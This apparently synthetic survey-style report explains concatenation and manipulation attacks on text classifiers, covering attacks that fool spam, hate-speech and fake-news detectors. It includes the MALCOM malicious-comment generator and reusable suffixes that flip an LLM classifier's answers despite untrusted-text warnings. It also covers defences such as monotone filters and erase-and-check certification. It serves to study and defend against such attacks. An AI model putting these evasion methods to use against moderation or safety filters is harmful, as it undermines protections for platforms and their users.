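# Concatenation attacks and manipulation attacks on text classifiers

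## The two kinds of attack and how they are defined

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Other classifiers sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, pick out hateful posts, or identify the language of a page. Someone who wants a different label can try to make the classifier err in two broad ways. A concatenation attack adds text before or after the original without changing it, while a manipulation attack changes the original's words or characters.

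Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, formally define the task as taking an input $x$ and a fixed set of classes $Y = \{y_1, \dots, y_M\}$ and returning one predicted class from $Y$. Most classifiers learn from texts that people have already labelled. The simplest ones treat a text as a "bag of words", ignoring word order and keeping only the count of each word. This crude method can work well on reviews because words such as "awesome" and "pathetic" are strong cues to the reviewer's opinion.

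### Adversarial examples and the true label

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model err. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng et al., 2019) writes it as $x' = x + \eta$, where $x$ is an original input that the model gets right, $f(x) = y$, and $\eta$ is a change that makes the model get the result wrong, $f(x') \neq y$. The plus sign comes from work on images, where $\eta$ is a faint pattern of noise, but for text $\eta$ stands for any change.

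Concatenation and manipulation attacks target a model that has finished training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes them as evasion rather than poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Spam filters were among the first targets, and NIST dates the demonstrations on simple filters to 2004. In 2013, researchers working on images discovered the same weakness in neural networks and coined the term "adversarial example".

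An attack counts only if the true label, the one a careful human reader would give, stays the same. If someone rewrites "I hated this film" as "I loved this film" and the classifier switches from negative to positive, the classifier is correct. This condition is easy to meet with images, because noise too faint to see doesn't change what the image shows. But *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation of the TextAttack attack library, points out that two texts cannot be indistinguishable unless they are identical. Researchers who edit text therefore rely on similarity, either of appearance (a few changed characters) or of meaning (a synonym or paraphrase).

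Added text needs a different test because it brings new meaning. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) required that the added sentence not contradict the correct answer, so that a human would still give that answer after reading the whole text. How carefully researchers check this varies. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked six classification tasks by adding text at the end. They could guarantee an unchanged label in two of the tasks, where a fixed rule sets the label (for example, whether two strings match). For the other four, they inspected a random sample by hand.

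### The two formulas

Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, set the two attacks side by side. They write the original text as a sequence of $L$ words, $w_1, \dots, w_L$. A substitution attack, the plainest form of manipulation, picks $N$ positions $n_1, \dots, n_N$ and puts a new word $w'_k$ at each position $n_k$. The text keeps its length, and the word $v_i$ that now stands at position $i$ is

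$$v_i = \begin{cases} w'_k & \text{if } i = n_k \text{ for some } k \\ w_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A concatenation attack keeps the whole sequence and puts $N$ new words after it:

$$w_1, \dots, w_L,\; w'_1, \dots, w'_N$$

Putting the new words in front instead gives the prefix version of the same attack.

To keep an attack small, Raina and Gales cap the number of edits, where an edit is one swap, addition or deletion of a word. Both formulas describe an attack of size $N$ by that measure, but the same number of edits can affect a text very differently. Adding ten words to a 19-word review leaves the complete review inside a 29-word text, while swapping ten words leaves only nine of the reviewer's words. A limit of "at most $N$ edits" is therefore a different restriction for each attack, and two results at the same $N$ are not automatically comparable.

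### One review, attacked twice

Jurafsky and Martin work through a classifier small enough to attack by hand. They train it on five short film reviews. The negative ones are "no surprises and very few laughs", "just plain boring" and "entirely predictable and lacks energy". The positive ones are "the most fun film of the summer" and "very powerful". Their test review is "predictable with no fun".

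For each word in the training reviews, the classifier estimates how common the word is in positive reviews and in negative ones, after adding one to every count so that no estimate is zero. The word's pull is the first estimate divided by the second. "Fun" and "summer" each have a pull of 2.34, which favours positive, while "predictable" and "no" each have 0.59, which favours negative. The classifier ignores words absent from the training reviews, such as "with". It starts from 2/3, because there were two positive training reviews and three negative ones, multiplies by the pull of each remaining word, and returns "positive" if the result is above 1.

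| Version | Text | Calculation | Classifier | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Predictable with no fun. | 2/3 × 0.59 × 0.59 × 2.34 = 0.54 | negative | negative |
| Concatenation | Predictable with no fun. Summer release. | 0.54 × 2.34 = 1.26 | positive | negative |
| Manipulation | Unsurprising with zero fun. | 2/3 × 2.34 = 1.56 | positive | negative |

Both attacks succeed with two edits, but in opposite ways. No human would read "summer release" as praise, but "summer" appeared in a favourable review in the classifier's training data, which is enough to outweigh the complaint, even though its wording is unchanged. The synonyms instead hide the complaint from the classifier. "Unsurprising" and "zero" are not in its vocabulary, so the only evidence left is "fun". The misspelling "predictab1e with n0 fun" would have the same effect.

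Either method can easily flip the output by changing the review's meaning, but such a change does not count as an attack. For example, after appending "Only joking, I loved it" or changing "no fun" to "great fun", a human would also call the review positive.

Much larger systems have failed in similar ways. In *T3*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019) added one odd sentence about expecting to see chickens walking around to a scathing Yelp restaurant review, and the classifier's rating changed from most negative to most positive. Zhang and colleagues reproduce an example of a manipulation attack, in which an attacker respelled "terrible" with the digit 1 and altered the word "weak" in a hostile film review. Amazon's commercial sentiment classifier rated the original 100% negative and the altered version 89% positive.

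### Where the terms come from

The word "concatenative" comes from Jia and Liang, who studied question answering, where a system must find the answer to a question in a given paragraph. They defined concatenative adversaries as those that turn a paragraph $p$, question $q$ and answer $a$ into $(p + s, q, a)$, adding a new sentence $s$ to the end of the paragraph and leaving everything else unchanged. They acknowledged that choosing the end was somewhat arbitrary and that the sentence could also go at the beginning.

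They also contrasted their attack with attacks on images, and later writers have often repeated the contrast. Noise in a picture exposes oversensitivity, because the model reacts to a change that does not matter. Their distractors, sentences that look relevant but leave the answer unchanged, expose overstability, because the model fails to react to a difference that does matter. For example, it treats a sentence about somebody else moving to Chicago in 1881 as if it said where Tesla moved in 1880. This contrast fits question answering better than classification in general. The word-counting classifier above errs on "Summer release" because it reacts to something irrelevant, so a concatenation attack can also expose oversensitivity.

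By 2018 the same division had appeared in research on hate speech. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) separates changes to words and word boundaries from "word appending", which leaves the original text unaltered. The survey by Zhang and colleagues then distinguished "concatenation adversaries" from "edit adversaries", the closest the field has to standard names. Wang and colleagues shortened the first to "concat attack" and contrasted it with changing words in place. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) kept the older adjective, using "concatenative adversarial examples" for tokens (words or pieces of words) appended to a classifier's input.

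Other papers classify attacks differently. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) sorts them by the size of the unit involved, so inserting a sentence is a "sentence-level" attack. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) groups replacing a word, deleting a character and inserting a phrase together as token-modification attacks, a class that includes some additions and most edits.

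In this report, a manipulation attack replaces, deletes, misspells or reorders parts of the original input. This is roughly what Zhang and colleagues call an edit adversary, although they count some additions as edits. The term has no settled meaning in the literature, and authors often use "manipulation" for anything an adversary does to an input. *Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) uses it more narrowly, for a "Word Manipulation Process" that inserts, substitutes or removes one word at a time. Because the attacker chooses the probability of each action, an attack that only inserts words would still count as manipulation under that usage, though not under the definition used here.

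### Border cases

Some attacks add text in places other than the beginning or end. Adding even a single word counts as manipulation here if the word becomes grammatically part of an existing sentence, because this alters the original sentence. For example, putting "hardly" before "boring" changes the sentence's meaning without deleting anything.

An infix, a self-contained phrase or sentence added inside a document, is harder to classify. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) reports that a parenthesis based on a true fact changed a text's predicted class from "Album" at 99.9% confidence to "Company" at 94.0%, and that a forged fact changed another's from "Means of Transportation" to "Film". *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022), on software that looks for unfair terms of service, tests the same short string at the beginning, middle and end of the text. An infix resembles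 concatenation because it keeps every original word, but the attacker has to be able to write inside the text, and the risk to the meaning is greater. Jia and Liang avoided the middle of the paragraph because a new sentence there can break the link between a pronoun and the name it refers to. This report therefore groups infixes with the evidence on added text but labels them separately.

A paraphrase of the whole text counts as manipulation because it replaces and reorders words and need not keep any of them. Roth and colleagues exclude paraphrases from token modification because they do not preserve the sentence structure. That is reasonable for a survey of word-by-word methods, but a paraphrase still changes the input about as much as an attack can.

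### What the attacker knows, and how far one attack reaches

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the model's error. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the model's outputs. NIST classes everything between full and minimal knowledge as grey-box. It also separates black-box attackers who see the model's confidence scores from those who see only the final label and so have less information to guide the attack.

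Howe and colleagues used white-box and black-box attacks, all of which append a suffix. Their white-box method, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with ten arbitrary tokens and improves them over many rounds. In each round, it uses gradients to find promising changes to a single token and keeps the best one. Their simplest black-box method appends ten random tokens, checks the output, and draws ten more if the classifier is still right.

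Most attacks are designed for one particular input, but a universal attack is a fixed piece of text that causes errors on many inputs. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) defined the version most used for text, a short sequence of tokens that produces a chosen prediction when an attacker concatenates it to any input from a dataset. Raina and Gales explain that universal attacks tend to be concatenations because the same $N$ words can follow any text. A substitution depends on which words the text contains and where they are, so a list of swaps for one review is mostly useless for the next.

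An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one the attacker used to build it. An attacker without access to the target can therefore train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and try the result on the target. Wallace and colleagues found that their triggers transferred to other models on every task they considered.

### Measures

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a given label, precision is the share of the classifier's assignments of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of inputs whose true label it is that the classifier identifies. In question answering, F1 measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers, which allows partial credit.

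Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. The measure excludes inputs the model already gets wrong because, as Howe and colleagues argue, errors on those inputs could reflect a lack of ability rather than weakness under attack. In an example from TextAttack's documentation, a film-review classifier got 157 of 200 reviews right, an accuracy of 78.5%. A character-editing attack flipped 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The classifier still got 29 of the 200 right, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5%.

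A paper can therefore report the same run as a success rate of 81.5% or as a 64-point fall in accuracy, and a reader comparing two papers has to check which figure each reports. The number of attempts also matters. The editing attack needed 32.7 queries on average to find a change that worked. The attack of Howe and colleagues keeps trying random suffixes until it succeeds or reaches its query limit, so its success rate depends partly on the limit the experimenters chose.

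## What the attacker controls and how the input is assembled

An attacker needs less access to add text than to edit existing text. Anyone with an account can add to a classifier's input by commenting under a news article, but only the publisher can change the article. Whether an attack is realistic depends on which part of the input the attacker can write, what they know about the model, whether they can prepare the attack in advance, and what the attack has to leave intact. It also depends on the software that cuts, cleans and joins the text before the model receives it.

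### Authors and outsiders

An attacker may write the entire input, as when a spammer writes an email, an abusive user writes a post, or a student writes an essay for a grading program to score. Such an attacker can add text, edit it, or do both. *All You Need is "Love"* assumes an adversary who has complete control of the input but must keep its hateful meaning.

An outsider can only add text, for example by commenting under an article or by putting a new document into the store from which a fact-checking system takes its evidence. *CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2025) treats editing an article and commenting on it as distinct capabilities, since the publisher controls the article while the comment section is open. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) similarly separates attacks on an article from attacks on the social context around it. An attacker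 who targets the social context need not write anything, because selectively inserting real user comments can also mislead a detector.

Researchers can easily assume that an attacker has more access than a real one would. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023) studies detectors that use information about who shares a story. A fraudster who has shared many real stories can make a fake one pass as real by sharing it too. The paper's attacker acts only through accounts they control, and the paper criticises most earlier attacks on such network-based models for assuming that an attacker could alter any account or link. The same criticism applies to attacks on text. An experiment that swaps words inside news articles tests what a dishonest publisher could do, but it is weak evidence about what a dishonest reader could do, since readers can't edit the article.

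### MALCOM: an attack from the comment section

Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, designed an attack for someone who does not own the article. Their targets were detectors that use readers' comments to help decide whether a story is fake. The attack adds comments and leaves the article untouched. If $x$ is the article, $C$ the list of existing comments and $C^{adv}$ the list of malicious ones, the attacker wants

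$$f(x,\; C \oplus C^{adv}) = L^*$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two lists and $L^*$ is the label the attacker has chosen. That label can be "real", to protect a fake story, or "fake", to discredit a real one. In one example, a detector correctly labelled a 2018 article from *The Guardian* as real. After the attacker added the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago", the detector labelled the article fake.

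MALCOM writes its comments with a neural network that produces one word at a time, given the article and some random numbers that vary the result. Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}^{MLE} + \mathcal{L}^{D} + \mathcal{L}^{H} + \mathcal{L}^{f}$$

MALCOM trains its comment generator with four losses. The first trains it to imitate real comments. The second trains it to produce comments that another network, which classifies comments as real or generated, will misclassify as real. The third keeps the comments close in topic to the articles' titles. The fourth uses gradients from a fake-news detector to push each comment towards the label the attacker wants. When Le and colleagues removed the second and third losses, attack rates stayed high, but the comments began to repeat a few words. To attack an article, MALCOM generates several comments and picks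 the one that best fits the article's topic.

They tested it on GossipCop, a set of 4,792 real and fake news articles from a fact-checking website, and PHEME, a set of 5,476 rumours and non-rumours about breaking news. They trained the generator against one detector, with full access to it, and then tried its comments on five others. The table gives the percentage of test articles that the detectors labelled "real", which was the attacker's goal in this experiment. Every row except the baseline and MALCOM starts from a real comment copied from a related article.

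| Comment added | GossipCop, known detector | GossipCop, unseen detectors | PHEME, known detector | PHEME, unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42 | 50–65 | 53 | 50–61 |
| Copied comment | 50 | 67–80 | 78 | 64–82 |
| Copied comment, one word altered (TextBugger) | 75 | 74–83 | 98 | 71–87 |
| Copied comment, fixed trigger words in front | 93 | 72–82 | 95 | 73–78 |
| MALCOM | 98 | 88–96 | 97 | 76–89 |

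These figures differ from the usual attack success rates. They cover articles that the detector would otherwise have labelled correctly, and a real article that stays "real" seems to count as a success. That would explain why the baseline is already around half, so the useful comparison is between rows. A copied comment alone moved most detectors well above the baseline, which suggests that they weighted readers' comments heavily.

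The conditions also favoured the attacker. The test articles had no other comments, as if newly published, so the malicious comment was the detector's only evidence from readers. In another test, on GossipCop articles with up to 20 existing comments, MALCOM kept a success rate of at least 80% as long as the attacker posted at least four comments for every ten already there, or eight for an article with twenty. The detectors were also fairly weak before the attack, with F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.78.

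Human moderators might not be much help in spotting machine-written comments. Crowd workers judged correctly whether a comment came from a machine 61% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. But with only 46 responses, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the difference.

Tong and colleagues later used large language models to write comments that distort facts, confuse the logic or play on emotions. On Weibo16, a Chinese dataset, these comments lowered the F1 of dEFEND, a detector that Le and colleagues had also attacked, from 0.90 to 0.73. They lowered the F1 of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model used as a detector, from 0.83 to 0.28. The test threads seem to have consisted entirely of malicious comments, which is a harsher test than adding a few to an honest discussion. Across three datasets, Tong and colleagues report that attack success rose from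 14.5% with no malicious comments to 28.7% with three. Since the 14.5% was measured without an attack, only the rise of about 14 points is evidence of harm from the comments.

### Knowledge of the model

Attackers have built both concatenation and manipulation attacks at every level of access to the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) describes two manipulation attacks that edit characters. HotFlip uses the model's gradients to choose the edit. DeepWordBug needs only the model's outputs. It ranks words by their effect on the output, then misspells the most important ones. Concatenation attacks vary as widely in the access they need. Jia and Liang's ADDSENT needs few queries, while their ADDANY needs many, along with the model's output probabilities.

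In the tests on unseen detectors, MALCOM's attacker could not query the target. The attacker had to train their own detector and hope that comments written to fool it would also fool the target. This is stricter than most black-box settings, but Le and colleagues made the attack easier by training both detectors on the same data. They argue that reliable labels for fake news are scarce and usually public, so an attacker and a platform would probably train on much of the same data. They left testing with different datasets to future work.

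### Preparing an attack in advance

Most early attacks on text were specific to one input, as *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) noted at the time. A universal addition is possible because the attacker can choose it for its average effect. Wallace and colleagues look for the trigger $t_{adv}$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(t_{adv}; t))\big]$$

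Here $t$ is an input drawn from the data $\mathcal{T}$, $\tilde{y}$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the classifier gives that label. The trigger should work even on a text written after the search, if that text is similar enough to those used in the search. The person using the trigger needs no access to the model and may have received the trigger from somebody else.

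Word substitutions rarely carry over to other texts in this way, because they depend on the particular text. For example, Raina and Gales use a method that ranks a text's words by importance and replaces the highest-ranked ones with synonyms.

Some edits are easier to reuse. A rule about characters, such as writing 3 for every "e", applies to almost any English text. Certain replacement words also work widely, as Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, found. They define the flip capability of a word $w$ as

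$$\kappa(w) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D^+ : f(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \in S(x,w)\}|}{|D^+|}$$

where $D^+$ is the set of texts that the classifier gets right and $S(x,w)$ contains every version of $x$ with one word replaced by $w$. On a classifier built on the language model BERT, the top 0.1% of words could flip as many as 38.7% of news texts and 49.4% of film reviews.

The phrase "for some" means that an attacker can prepare the words in advance but still has to find the right position for them in each text. The measure also doesn't account for whether the resulting text makes sense. The attack that Xu and colleagues built from it keeps a list of 50 strong words, tries them at different positions, and then selects for fluency and similar meaning.

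*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) compared searching for text to add to each document with preparing one suffix to reuse across a dataset. Both attacks targeted Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a text by giving a probability for each permitted answer. Across nine datasets, separate searches of up to 2,000 queries each changed the answer for 58 of 180 documents (32%). One suffix per dataset, found using ten documents, changed the answer for 114 of 264 new documents (43%), while a neutral note changed none.

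The comparison was unequal. The search for the prepared suffix could test 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, at one query per document. That is about 50,000 queries, as many as 25 full searches for single documents. The success rate of the single-document searches was also still rising when they reached their limit. Even so, an attacker with hundreds of documents would do better with the prepared suffix, since each new document needs no further queries.

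Some suffixes also worked on questions they were not made for. When Liu and colleagues applied each suffix to the other eight datasets, it changed 18% of answers on average. The rate varied widely, and one suffix changed 90–100% of answers on five of the datasets.

### What the attack must preserve

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match. The stream has to get past software that looks for copyrighted video and still be enjoyable to watch. Viewers don't mind obvious changes, so the streamer can crop the picture or add a large border. Similarly, a spammer needs the recipient to understand the offer, but can use strange spellings or add an irrelevant paragraph at the end, even if the recipient is likely to notice. A student has to make less noticeable changes to an essay if a teacher might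 read it.

An attacker who edits existing words has to preserve their meaning. Xu and colleagues asked people whether the original label still applied after their one-word replacements, and it did in 87% of the news examples and 93% of the film reviews. The rest were not valid attacks, even though they had changed the classifier's output.

An outsider cannot damage the original text, but the added text has to get past moderation and must not change the true label. Liu and colleagues banned words related to the classification question from the suffix. If the question was whether a news story was about sport, for example, the suffix could not contain "sport", "team" or "league". A comment cannot make a false news article true, but one that distorts the facts might mislead a careful human reader as well as the classifier. A fact-checker's verdict on the article is therefore a better standard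 for the true label than a reader's impression of the whole page.

### From the attacker's text to the model's input

Most systems process a text before classifying it. If $T$ stands for all of this processing, the output for an attacked text $x'$ is $f(T(x'))$. A step blocks an attack completely if it produces the same result for the attacked text as for the original text $x$, so that $T(x') = T(x)$.

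Basic text cleaning can undo small edits. The hate speech models in *All You Need is "Love"* convert text to lower case and remove punctuation. This would reverse an attack that only changed capital letters or put full stops inside words, but it would not remove added words.

Removing quoted or hidden text before classification should block additions placed there, such as white text on a white page or a false passage in an email's quoted history. It should not affect edits to the visible message. It could also help an author who disguises abuse as a quotation, because the filter would delete the words the classifier needs. These are inferences from how such filters work, not experimental results.

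Spelling correction should undo many misspellings but leave synonyms and fluent additions unchanged, and wrong corrections could introduce new errors. This is also an inference, but Le and colleagues tested something similar by deleting comments that had more than one suspicious word or strayed from the article's topic. The attack rates of TextBugger and HotFlip, which alter words, fell by a reported 68% and 66%, while MALCOM's comments passed the filter most often. Raina and Gales exclude character-level attacks because they are so easy to detect. Detection may be harder on social media, where the spelling check also rejected about a third of the genuine comments.

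How a system joins the title, body and comments determines how much weight an outsider's text receives. One detector in the MALCOM study turns each comment into a vector and averages these vectors before adding the article's vector. With $n$ genuine comments and $k$ malicious ones, the attacker supplies $k/(n+k)$ of that average. This is the whole average on a new article with no genuine comments, and 29% when there are eight malicious comments and twenty genuine ones. Another detector reads only the comments, which gives an outsider even more influence. If a system joins all the text into one string without marking who wrote each part, it could treat a comment as part of the article, though this is an inference.

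Truncation cuts a text at a maximum length. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of how language models judge repeated news, kept the first 2,500 characters of each article. The detectors in the MALCOM study used the first ten comments. Truncation removes a suffix beyond the limit or an eleventh comment, but edits near the beginning survive. A prefix pushes the end of the original out of the input, so the attacker adds and deletes text at once. Commenters can rarely do this because their text normally comes after the article. If the system joins the article and comments before truncating them, a long article may remove every comment.

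Long documents are sometimes split into chunks, and the effect of added text then depends mainly on how the system combines the chunk scores. Suppose an abusive post forms one chunk with a score of 0.9, and its author adds two harmless chunks that score 0.1 each. The average is 0.37, below a threshold of 0.5, so the post gets through. If the system uses the highest score instead, the post still scores 0.9 and is flagged. These scores are invented, and the example assumes that the added text does not share a chunk with the abuse. Under the highest-score rule, an author who edits the abusive text instead of adding to it must disguise every offending chunk. The same rule makes it easier to get an innocent document flagged, because one bad chunk is enough.

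A system that uses a language model puts the text into a prompt template along with a question. Jev keeps the developer's question and the untrusted text in separate fields, which stops an outsider from changing the question. This separation did not stop the suffixes, although ordinary appended instructions failed. Liu and colleagues also added a warning that the text was untrusted, but five of the nine suffixes worked just as well. A template should make little difference to edits, because they are part of the text the model has to judge.

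| Assumption | Concatenation attack | Manipulation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Write access | A place to add text, such as a comment box | The original text |
| Possible attackers | Authors and outsiders | Authors, publishers and editors |
| Knowledge of the model | Anything from none to full access | Anything from none to full access |
| Preparation | One addition can work on unseen texts | Usually a new search for each text; some rules and words are reusable |
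| What must survive | The true label, despite the new text | The meaning of the words that change |
| Steps that can block or weaken it | Truncation at the end, removal of hidden text, highest-score rule for abusive chunks | Lower-casing, removal of punctuation, spelling correction |
| Steps that can help it | Truncation after a prefix, averaging over chunks, few genuine comments | Wrong spelling corrections |

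## What can be shown by argument and proof

Part of the difference between the two attacks can be shown without experiments, because it follows from what labels mean and how classifiers add up evidence. An attack has to leave the true label unchanged, which is easy to do by adding text for some labels and hard for others.

### When added text leaves the true label alone

Hate speech and spam labels depend on whether a text contains an offending part. A threat followed by a cake recipe is still a threat, so *All You Need is "Love"* could append harmless words to hateful posts without changing their correct label. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) describes the same property in malware. A malicious program remains just as malicious when attackers add unused, harmless-looking sections to it. The exceptions are additions that change how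 a reader understands the offending words. For example, adding "A man shouted this at my sister on the bus" turns abuse into a report of abuse.

Sentiment labels and essay scores depend on the whole text, so adding to the text can change the correct answer. If a diner writes "The soup was cold" and adds "Everything else was the best I have eaten all year", a classifier that switches to "positive" is right. A fair attack on a sentiment classifier can therefore add only neutral material, such as the date of the visit. In an essay, even neutral material can change the correct score, because irrelevance is a fault. A paragraph about football in an essay on photosynthesis should lower the score, so a grading program that raises it is clearly wrong, but one that lowers it slightly may be correct.

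Other labels describe a relation between two texts. In textual entailment, the classifier decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Fact verification is similar, with evidence as the premise and a claim as the hypothesis. The effect of an added sentence depends on which text it is added to. In strict logic, the rules are as follows.

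| True label | Sentence added to the premise | Sentence added to the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Never changes | Stays only if the premise also entails the new sentence |
| Contradiction | Never changes | Never changes |
| Neutral | Can become entailment or contradiction | Can become contradiction, but not entailment |

Adding a tautology, a statement that cannot be false, leaves the correct label unchanged in every cell of the table, which is why Naik and colleagues appended tautologies in their tests. But everyday inference is less strict than logic. Most people would accept that "Anna boarded the Leeds train" supports "Anna travelled to Leeds", until someone adds "She got off before it left". A human therefore still has to check the label, even where it should not change according to the table.

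A manipulation attack usually has to alter the words that determine the label, so it can change the true label. A misspelled slur is still a slur if readers can decode it. Replacing "poor" with "dreadful" in a review keeps the complaint but makes it stronger, which matters if the label is a star rating. Misspellings in an essay can lower its true score if the teacher grades spelling. When the task is fact verification, changing a name or a number usually changes the answer.

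### Averages and highest scores

Adding harmless words to a text can lower its average word score but not its highest word score, as with the chunks of a long document. An invented example also shows how additions compare with edits. Suppose a hate speech classifier gives each word a score, positive for words typical of hateful posts and negative for words typical of harmless ones, and flags a post if the average is above zero. A 50-word post contains seven hateful words that score +3 each, and the other 43 words sum to −1, so the total is +20 and the average is 0.4.

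The attacker can append harmless words that score −1 each, or misspell the seven hateful words so that the classifier no longer recognises them and scores them zero. The table compares the averaging classifier with one that flags a post if its highest word score is 2 or more. None of the other 43 words scores that high.

| Version of the post | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20/50 = 0.40, flagged | 3, flagged |
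| 21 harmless words appended | −1/71 = −0.01, not flagged | 3, flagged |
| Seven hateful words misspelled | −1/50 = −0.02, not flagged | below 2, not flagged |

Each misspelling lowers the total by 3, while each appended word lowers it by only 1. But the attacker can run out of misspellings, because the post has only seven hateful words and readers must still be able to understand them. The attacker can append any number of words, so even a total of +200 could be brought below zero with 201 harmless words.

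More generally, suppose a text has $n$ words with a total score of $S$, the classifier flags averages above a threshold $\tau$, and each appended word scores $-a$. The average falls below the threshold once the number of appended words $k$ satisfies

$$k > \frac{S - \tau n}{a + \tau}$$

If the threshold is zero, no number of added neutral words ($a = 0$) will work. If it is 0.2, 51 neutral words are enough, because they lower the average to 20/101. Dilution alone can therefore defeat a classifier that averages, even if nothing in the added text counts as evidence of harmlessness.

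The highest-score rule removes this weakness, but it still makes false alarms easier to cause. Neural networks learn their own ways of combining words, so the example shows how each attack can work but doesn't show how well it works on any particular system.

### How many attacks there are to choose from

Someone who may append any three tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 has $30{,}000^3 = 2.7 \times 10^{13}$ suffixes to choose from. Someone who may replace three words of a 100-word text, with ten acceptable synonyms for each word, has far fewer options:

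$$\binom{100}{3} \times 10^3 \approx 1.6 \times 10^8$$

At 1,000 queries a second, trying every set of three synonym substitutions would take about two days, while trying every three-token suffix would take more than 850 years. The gap widens as the attack grows, because a fourth suffix token multiplies the number of choices by 30,000 and a fourth substitution multiplies it by about 240.

This difference comes from the need to preserve meaning. If the attacker could replace the three words with any tokens, there would be about $4.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible versions, far more than the number of suffixes. Replacements have to be synonyms because they replace words that matter, whereas a reader can often ignore a suffix. The suffix attack's advantage shrinks when the suffix has to be fluent or avoid words related to the question.

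A concatenation attack can fail even though there are more possible suffixes than edits. A suffix leaves the original text unchanged, so all $2.7 \times 10^{13}$ suffixes fail if the classifier ignores text at the end. Edits can remove evidence that the classifier relies on.

### Classifiers whose "bad" score cannot fall

A classifier is monotone if adding text can never lower its "bad" score. The highest-score rule has this property. Fleshman and colleagues obtained it in another way, by forbidding negative weights. Their spam filter checks which of the 10,000 most common words appear in an email. It sets $x_i = 1$ if word $i$ appears and $x_i = 0$ if it does not, and it flags the email when

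$$\sum_i w_i x_i \geq |b|, \qquad w_i \geq 0$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$ and $|b|$ is a threshold learned in training. Adding text can only turn zeros into ones. No weight is negative, so the sum stays the same or rises, and an email that the filter flagged before the addition remains flagged. This holds even if the attacker knows every weight.

The proof doesn't cover edits, because deleting or misspelling a word can change its feature from one to zero. A spammer who writes "fr3e" instead of "free" still removes the weight of "free" from the sum.

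Fleshman and colleagues tested the idea on two public email collections, one of 37,822 emails from 2006 and one of 75,419 from 2007. The attacker knew the classifier's weights and appended the words most typical of legitimate mail. The performance figures below are for unattacked emails.

| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Spam that added words got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 0.974 | 0.993 | All, with 7 words |
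| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 0.912 | 0.820 | None |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 0.999 | 0.999 | All, with 4 words |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 0.962 | 0.940 | None |

Accuracy falls because the filter can no longer use signs that an email is legitimate. If a colleague's message contains the word "free", words like "meeting" and "agenda" can't offset it. On the 2006 emails, the non-negative filter missed 18% of spam. It also flagged about 15% of legitimate mail, assuming the test emails contained the same share of spam as the whole collection. Fleshman and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy is acceptable where attackers are active, but few people would tolerate a filter that blocks that much legitimate mail.

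A neural network that detects malware lost less accuracy, falling from 94.1% to 89.4%, while the share of malicious files that could evade it by adding content fell from 95.4% to 0.6%. In theory, that share should have fallen to zero. The network padded short files to a fixed length, and it had learned to count the padding as slight evidence of malware. Adding content, even random bytes, replaced some of the padding and so lowered the file's malware score.

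The same problem can arise with text, because the guarantee holds only if an addition never removes or weakens something the classifier already counts. A prefix that causes truncation breaks this condition. Measuring each word's share of the text also breaks it, because every added word reduces the share of the others.

A monotone filter also protects in only one direction, because an attacker can still make an innocent text look malicious by adding suspicious words. Fleshman and colleagues assume that nobody wants to do this to a harmless program. That is reasonable for malware but less so for news or social media, where an outsider may want to discredit a genuine article, as one version of the MALCOM attack does. The method does not suit sentiment classification either, because praise added to a complaint should be able to change the label.

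### Proofs against added text

Certified robustness is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's output. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives such a proof for added text. Its method, erase-and-check, uses an ordinary classifier as a filter to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, even though an attacker might be able to fool that classifier directly.

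To guard against a suffix of up to $d$ tokens, the method deletes the last token of the text it receives, then the last two, and so on up to $d$. It runs the filter on the full text and every shortened version, and flags the text if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most $d$ tokens, one of these versions is exactly the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the method also flags the attacked text, whatever the suffix contains.

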